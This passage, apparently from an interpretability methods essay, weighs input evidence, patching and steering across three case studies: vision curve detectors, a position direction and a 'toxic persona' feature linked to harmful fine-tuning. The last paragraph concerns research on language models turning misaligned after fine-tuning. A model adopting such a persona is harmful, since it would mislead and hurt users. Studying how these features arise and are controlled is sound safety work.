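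With the curve detectors, different kinds of input evidence corrected one another. Tracing contributions back to the lower layer ruled out the clock explanation. Judged by shape, a neuron in the next layer looked like an upward curve detector with odd secondary responses, but photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans. No result from the output could correct the description of either the curve detectors or this neuron, so we can't tell from this evidence which classes depend on them.

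For the position direction, input evidence corrected a conclusion from patching. Patching either the MLP direction or the residual-stream direction on new sentences changed the output. Measuring the activations that ordinary sentences produce at each place distinguished the two. This required only a record of how the components' outputs differed between the two name orders, not optimized prompts.

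In the toxic persona work, steering ruled out most of the features whose descriptions had looked promising. The descriptions also helped to find effective features that a ranking by activation shift would have missed. "Controls" is therefore a fair summary of the steering results. "Mediates" is plausible, and the ablations during training support it for a related direction. Establishing it for the toxic persona feature requires holding that feature at its value before the harmful fine-tuning.
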